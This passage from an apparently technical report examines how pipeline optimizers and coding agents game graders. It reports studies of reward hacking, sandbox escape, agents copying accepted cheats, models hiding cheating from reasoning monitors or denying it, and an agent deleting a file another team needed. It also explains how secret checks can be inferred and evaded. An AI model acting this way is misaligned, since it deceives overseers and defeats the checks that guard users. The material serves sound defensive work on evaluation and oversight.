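Hidden scores can also guide the search itself, as in AIDE². Its research agents see a public score for each task, but the system grades their final solutions on private data and keeps a rewritten agent only if its grade beats the previous best. In an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

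Srikanth and colleagues then tested three of the agents on KernelBench tasks not used in the search. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for an intermediate one and 32% for the final one. This is encouraging, but there were only 38 test cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% amounts to about nine cases. The experiment also doesn't show what caused the fall. One of the changes was a reminder in the prompt that a private test would decide the score, and that reminder alone may have lowered the rate.

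The private grade in AIDE² is only partly hidden, because the agent that proposes the rewrites receives the grades of earlier versions. After enough proposals, a search can overfit to these grades even without access to the data behind them. The company should therefore use one group of questions to select a version and a separate group for a single final test.

### Finding loopholes before a search

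In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, candidates cannot edit the evaluation function, but users still have to deal with loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for more than 2,300 experiments over three months. It also draws on earlier work with experts inside the company.

Those experts usually began with a clear mathematical goal, but they recognized many of the conditions for a valid answer only after seeing the first results. Besides tricks like the false list type, some candidates improved their scores slightly by chance. The experts spent many months learning how to state problems so that the search would produce valid solutions.

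A full search can take several days and thousands of model calls, so the developers added a trial stage. An assistant turns the user's description into a starting program and an evaluation function. The user runs both in a sandbox and sees the scores and, where possible, a picture of the solution. A critique agent, the model reviewer mentioned earlier, also looks for known ways to game the score. The user can then correct the evaluation function and try again before starting the full search.

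The company could run a similar trial with a few deliberately bad candidates. One might return an empty reply, another tell every customer to contact support, and a third copy out whole documents in case they contain the answer. If the grader gives any of them a good score, the optimizer is likely to find the same weakness.

Some loopholes still appear during a search, so people need a way to change the scorer. Limit 6 allows this because it restricts only the search. When the company corrects the grader, it should apply the new version to all earlier candidates. If it saved their replies, it can regrade them without rerunning the pipelines. It should then resume from the best candidate under the corrected score, since the current leader may have inherited its advantage from a candidate that exploited the loophole.

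## Whether the checks hold against an optimizer that reasons about them

Some of the company's checks are sound, and others will occasionally miss a violation. How much a miss matters depends on how many candidates the search tries. Suppose that a share v of the optimizer's proposals break a limit, and that the check misses a share m of those. Each proposal then has a chance of vm of breaking the limit and passing anyway. If the proposals are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of N gets through is

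1 − (1 − vm)^N

For v, take 0.42%, the rate at which GPT-4 dropped the sandbox in the STOP experiments by Zelikman and colleagues. Assume that the check misses 5% of violations:

| Proposals | Chance that at least one violation gets through |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1.3% |
| 1,500 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 88% |

A check that catches 95% of violations is good enough for a short search, but over 10,000 proposals it has an 88% chance of missing at least one. To keep that chance below 1%, a check could miss only about one violation in 4,200. Adding a second check that also misses 5% would lower the chance from 88% to 10%, provided the two checks' mistakes are unrelated.

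### What changes when the optimizer learns

The formula treats v and m as fixed, but both can rise during a search because a pipeline optimizer reads the results of its earlier proposals. A check that misses 5% of violations may catch nineteen kinds every time and always miss a twentieth. Once the optimizer proposes a candidate with the twentieth kind and the search builds on it, the check misses every violation that follows, which raises m. The share of proposals that break the limit, v, also grows because later candidates inherit the violation. If v reached 5% and m reached 20%, a search of 60 proposals would have a 45% chance of letting at least one violation through.

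A single candidate that evades the checks can decide the result, because the search returns the candidate with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues scored candidates with a line of code that compared predictions with correct answers. One kind of candidate returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scorer reported an accuracy of over 1,000%, which is higher than any valid candidate can score.

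Agents can also learn to cheat from rejected examples. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In one experiment, a model reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Each cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", was then shown to a different agent, and 59 of these 172 agents also cheated.

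That 34% is hard to interpret without a baseline. With no earlier work to read, the same model cheated in 4 of 68 cases (6%) under one set of instructions. It cheated in 30 of 68 (44%) when it worked alone and the instructions added that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The agents may therefore have learned a lot or only a little from the rejected examples.

In another of Vaid's experiments, 96% of agents copied a teammate's cheat when they saw that the system had accepted it. This fell to 68% when a added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, although the record still contained code that passed the test. Cheating rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six teammates whose correct code had failed.

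A pipeline optimizer mostly reads its own earlier candidates, and Vaid tested a similar situation. When an accepted cheat appeared in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when the same cheat appeared as a teammate's. But the results differ greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

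When a candidate breaks a limit, the company could keep its code outside the optimizer's folders and leave only a line there that names the limit. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread, so the company can't yet assume that it does.

### Why a sound check can ignore the optimizer's intelligence

A sound check misses no violations, so m is zero and the formula gives zero for every v and N. A cleverer optimizer can propose more violations, and propose them faster, but none will get through. Odersky and colleagues rely on this in TACIT, their type-checking system for agents' code. They treat the model that writes the code as "potentially byzantine", meaning it may behave in any way, even as an attacker's willing accomplice. They have to trust the compiler and the software around it, but not the model.

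The argument has four premises:

1. What the checker examines is enough to decide whether a candidate obeys the limit.
2. The checker is correct.
3. The program that runs is the one that the checker examined.
4. The formal condition captures the limit that the company meant.

If all four premises are true, every accepted candidate obeys the limit, whoever wrote it. Limit 2 comes close to meeting all four. The proxy receives every model call, counting to eight takes a few lines of code, the count applies to the program that is running, and "at most eight calls" is almost exactly what the company wants. For other limits, at least one premise is open to serious objection, and wherever a premise is false, the optimizer's intelligence can again affect whether the limit holds.

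Some limits depend on facts that never reach the checker. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark task that asks an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The tests run inside a container, where overwriting the file first leaves the same traces as only deleting it, so no test run there can detect whether the agent skipped the overwriting.

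The usual response is to check something easier. The company did this with limit 2 when it moved the count from the candidate's code to the proxy, replacing a hard question about programs with simple arithmetic. It can do the same with many limits if it accepts rejecting some good candidates. This is hard to do with free-text prompts. Unless the company fixes them in advance, the argument for sound checks does not apply to them, and the company depends on a reviewer that can be wrong.

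The checker's correctness is also hard to establish, because Scala's compiler is a large program and its capability tracking is still experimental. An optimizer that reads the compiler's source code and tries unusual constructions could find a bug that no ordinary programmer would ever hit. OpenAI's internal model has already done something similar by finding and using a flaw in its sandbox.

The trusted part of a checker can be small enough for people to inspect closely or even prove correct, as with the few lines that count calls or the simple proof checker in Necula's method. Fixing a bug in the checker also fixes it for every later candidate, whereas nobody can repair a reviewer's judgment in this way. Both defences work well for the call counter but less well for a whole compiler. If the company relies on a compiler, it should keep the sandbox behind it so that a candidate has to defeat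 two different mechanisms.

A correct check helps only if the candidate that runs is the one that was checked. A candidate may write new code at run time, as AFlow's Programmer operator does, or a model may mistranslate an approved flowchart into Python. Someone may also edit the file between approval and deployment. An optimizer that understands the procedure could exploit any of these gaps, but the company can close them with ordinary engineering. The runner can store a hash of the approved candidate and run only that copy from a read-only disk. The company can ban code that a candidate writes at run time, or check it when it is written, as LACUNA does. Of the four premises, this is the one that careful work can bring closest to true.

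The specification is the weakest point, and it gives a capable optimizer its greatest advantage. The checker tests candidates against a formula, and the optimizer can look for candidates that satisfy the formula but defeat its purpose. The earlier candidate that switched on the model's own web search did this, and its proof was valid. Nobody can list all such gaps beforehand, and a stronger optimizer will find more of them.

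The size of the gap between a condition and what the company wants varies, however. "At most eight calls" leaves little room for a clever reading, but "No model output decides which step runs next" leaves a lot, because it is only a rough way to ask for a predictable pipeline. A sound check of an imperfect condition is still useful. Everything it accepts satisfies the condition, so a reviewer can concentrate on how the condition differs from what the company wants.

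### Checks that work only while they stay secret

A check depends on secrecy if it would stop working once its source code was pasted into the optimizer's prompt. The proxy would still block the ninth call, but a search for forbidden words would fail as soon as the optimizer tried to get past it. Zelikman and colleagues counted sandbox violations by searching the generated code for either of two short strings. That gave a usable estimate because the models weren't trying to avoid the strings, but it would be a poor defence against a model with access to them.

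A check should hold even when the optimizer knows how it works. Cryptographers have applied this standard to ciphers since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Model reviewers, word lists and spot checks all fall short of the standard to some degree, but they still catch unintentional mistakes and careless shortcuts, which may be most of the violations a search produces.

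An optimizer can also learn a secret rule during a search, because each acceptance or rejection gives it information about the rule. Suppose the company rejects replies above a certain length and keeps the threshold secret. If the threshold is a whole number from 1 to 2,000, an optimizer can find it within 11 tries, since each result can halve the range. Even a search that isn't trying to find the threshold will eventually settle just below it if it keeps whatever passes.

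The test environment can reveal to an agent that a solution already exists. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, studied coding agents at Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. The test problems were real bugs that people had since fixed. In one case, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the test machine contained a later version of the software. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and began searching for the published solution instead of working one out.

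Some information must still be kept secret from the optimizer, such as the held-out questions. Each verdict based on those questions reveals a little about them.

### How much to explain after a rejection

When a check rejects a candidate, the company has to decide how much to tell the optimizer. Detailed messages help it fix honest mistakes. The recurring compiler errors in TACIT were ordinary slips, such as forgetting that a value might be missing, and the agents corrected them by reading the messages. Without detailed messages, an optimizer has to guess which of several hundred lines caused the rejection, and it may discard a good idea because of a typing error.

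The same detail shows the optimizer where the boundary lies. This is harmless if the check is sound, because a candidate right at the boundary still obeys the limit. If a correct compiler reports that a function uses the courier capability where the rules don't allow it, the optimizer can only remove the call or give up. If the check is unsound, the optimizer can also keep the violation and remove whatever revealed it, and a message such as "rejected: the code contains the word *socket*" shows it what to remove.

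Vaid cites Baker and colleagues (2025), whose monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. An optimizer with fixed weights won't change as deeply during a search, but it can read why the reviewer objected and write the next candidate accordingly. The number of attempts also matters. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that a model instructed to produce harmful training data got it past a safety screen when it had enough attempts.

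A reasonable policy therefore depends on the check:

| Check | What the optimizer receives after a rejection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schema, type checker or call counter | The full error message | Exact knowledge of the rule doesn't help a candidate break it |
| Model reviewer | The number of the limit, without the evidence | The evidence shows what to hide |
| Held-out questions | Nothing during the search | Each verdict reveals something about the questions |

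The drawback of the middle row is that an honest optimizer told only "limit 5" may not know which prompt caused the problem and may repeat the mistake. HarnessEvolve's reviewer gives its reasons but allows at most three revisions, which limits how much the optimizer can learn about any one case. The company could do the same and send the candidate to a person after the last failed revision.

The wording of a message may matter too. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's unlabeled cheat. When an honest teammate also posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 did. So a rejection should probably restate the rule, and it should offer a permitted alternative, such as reporting that no allowed candidate can solve the problem.

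Warnings work much less well once the system has accepted a violation. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. If the company discovers a false acceptance mid-search, it should remove the candidate and all its descendants, because a note to the optimizer won't be enough.

### Attacking the checks before the optimizer does

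For checks that can't be sound, the company can look for weaknesses in advance. Zhong and colleagues automated this work for benchmark scorers. They first asked three leading models to find ways of passing 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them, and the models succeeded on 323, or 16%. The models couldn't read the scoring code. The team then built a loop with three roles:

1. An attacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
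2. A fixer changes the scorer so that it rejects the successful attack.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. The system keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, played the attacker and the fixer. For most of the process the attacker could read the scorer's code. Afterwards the team tested the hardened scorers against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which couldn't read the code. In some tests it received descriptions of exploits that other people had published, and in others it had no hints. The team used KernelBench, the set of graphics-processor tasks, and 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which cover many kinds of command-line work:

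| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits that succeeded | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints that succeeded | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions that passed | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The two benchmarks probably differ because the KernelBench tasks in this experiment all use the same scorer, so a fix that the loop found on one task protected every other task. The final scorer contained fixes from 13 tasks, none of them the task that the team used for the final test. In effect, the loop ran about a hundred parallel searches for loopholes in one small program. Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests and share only some standard code around them, so most of that work has to start again for each task.

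The known exploits also have different targets. Most of those for KernelBench target how the scorer measures speed and compares results, which the fixer can rewrite. Those for Terminal Bench target the environment around the tests, on a machine the attacker has just been using. A better test doesn't help much if the attacker controls the machine that runs it. The company's design avoids this problem by scoring plain-text replies on a separate machine.

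The zeros for KernelBench only cover attackers who could not adapt to the scorer. The team generated the attacks once and scored the same programs against each version of the scorer, and the attackers saw neither the code nor any verdict. A pipeline optimizer, by contrast, gets a verdict after every candidate. The experiment suggests that better-informed attackers would do better. In two cases, attackers who could read the scorer found an exploit that never appeared in 49 attempts by attackers who couldn't. The attackers who could read the code were still finding new exploits when the team stopped the loop.

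Some of the fixes blocked legitimate solutions. On KernelBench, the team used a fixed reference solution instead of the solver to save money. The reference solution did not use the standard method of submitting a program, which the task instructions recommend, so when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, the reference solution still passed. In the eleventh round, the fixer tested its own honest solution, found that it failed and narrowed the defence, but later rounds copied the broad version back from other tasks. The final scorer stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. The 98% in the table comes from an extra step, in which the fixer saw a failed honest solution and relaxed two of the defences.

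That relaxation didn't make the final version easier to exploit, but it had that effect earlier. In the fifth round, the strict scorer let through 5% of the known exploits and no honest solutions, while the relaxed one let through 41% of the exploits and 98% of the honest solutions. On Terminal Bench, where a model did play the solver, hardening still lowered the pass rate of honest attempts by 11 percentage points. In one task, the fixer added a test that also rejected a valid alternative solution.

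The company could use the same loop on its grader and its model reviewer. One model would try to write a candidate that breaks a limit but passes review, another would tighten the review, and a third would submit permitted candidates to check that they still pass. The attacking model should have the reviewer's full instructions, even if the optimizer never sees them. On KernelBench, when the attackers couldn't read the scorer's code and fixes weren't shared between tasks, 52% of the known exploits still worked after hardening. Giving the attackers the code reduced that to 2%. Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their model calls cost about $5,000, so one loop on one reviewer should cost much less.

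### Whether stronger models break more limits

Stronger models committed more violations in several experiments. In the STOP experiments, GPT-4 dropped the sandbox 3.5 times as often as GPT-3.5. In Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues found suspected cheating only by the stronger of two models. The weaker model produced fewer candidates, but that doesn't explain the difference. If its 101 candidates per run had been flagged at the stronger model's lowest rate, 7.8%, each run would have had about eight flags, but there were none. Still, two runs per condition, with candidates that descend from each other, are weak evidence for a general rule.

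Jain's study at Cursor has more data. The team ran coding agents in an ordinary environment and then in a sealed one that hid the project's history and limited internet access to a few package registries. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than one point lower in the sealed environment. The newer Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, dropped 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. A model that audited the transcripts judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions in the ordinary environment had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving one.

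On a second benchmark, Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 9.1 at the highest, though the loss dipped in between. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost less on that benchmark, 3.8 and 3.4 points at their highest settings. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 7.5 points there and 20.7 on the first benchmark, the largest loss of all. These gaps probably overstate cheating somewhat, because a sealed environment also blocks honest uses of the web.

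Newer results show that training can outweigh capability. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The test also counts behavior other than interfering with scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

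Exploit rates also vary widely in other tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 models on multi-step tasks, they range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. A low rate in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most of them didn't admit it when asked, so the company shouldn't accept the optimizer's own account as evidence that a candidate is clean.

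The results are easier to reconcile if we separate a model's ability to find exploits from its inclination to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, that researchers had trained on examples of exploits. When asked to look for new kinds of exploits, each model found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

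In the formula, inclination mostly determines v, the share of proposals that break a limit. Ability probably has more effect on m, because a capable model can find violations that the check misses. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes from recent evidence that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways. A strong, well-trained optimizer may therefore break limits rarely but be hard to catch when it does. A low overall rate of cheating would not show how hard the violations are to catch.

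A model's inclination to cheat also depends on its instructions. Jain notes that attempts to cheat became more frequent when the team told the model to work without stopping. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about what the system accepts had a large effect. An optimizer's prompt usually includes both, since it asks for ever higher scores and explains how the search selects candidates. The company should measure v under its own prompt, for example by running a short search in a sandbox and reading every candidate.

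Suppose, for illustration, that models broke the company's limits as often as they cheated in Gray Swan's test, and that the check again missed 5% of violations. The chance of at least one violation getting through in a search of 60 proposals would be 2.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% with Grok 4.7. Over 10,000 proposals, it would be 98% even with GPT-6.2 Astra. Choosing an optimizer that rarely breaks the limits therefore greatly reduces the risk in a short search, but for a long one the company needs a check that misses far fewer violations, or none.
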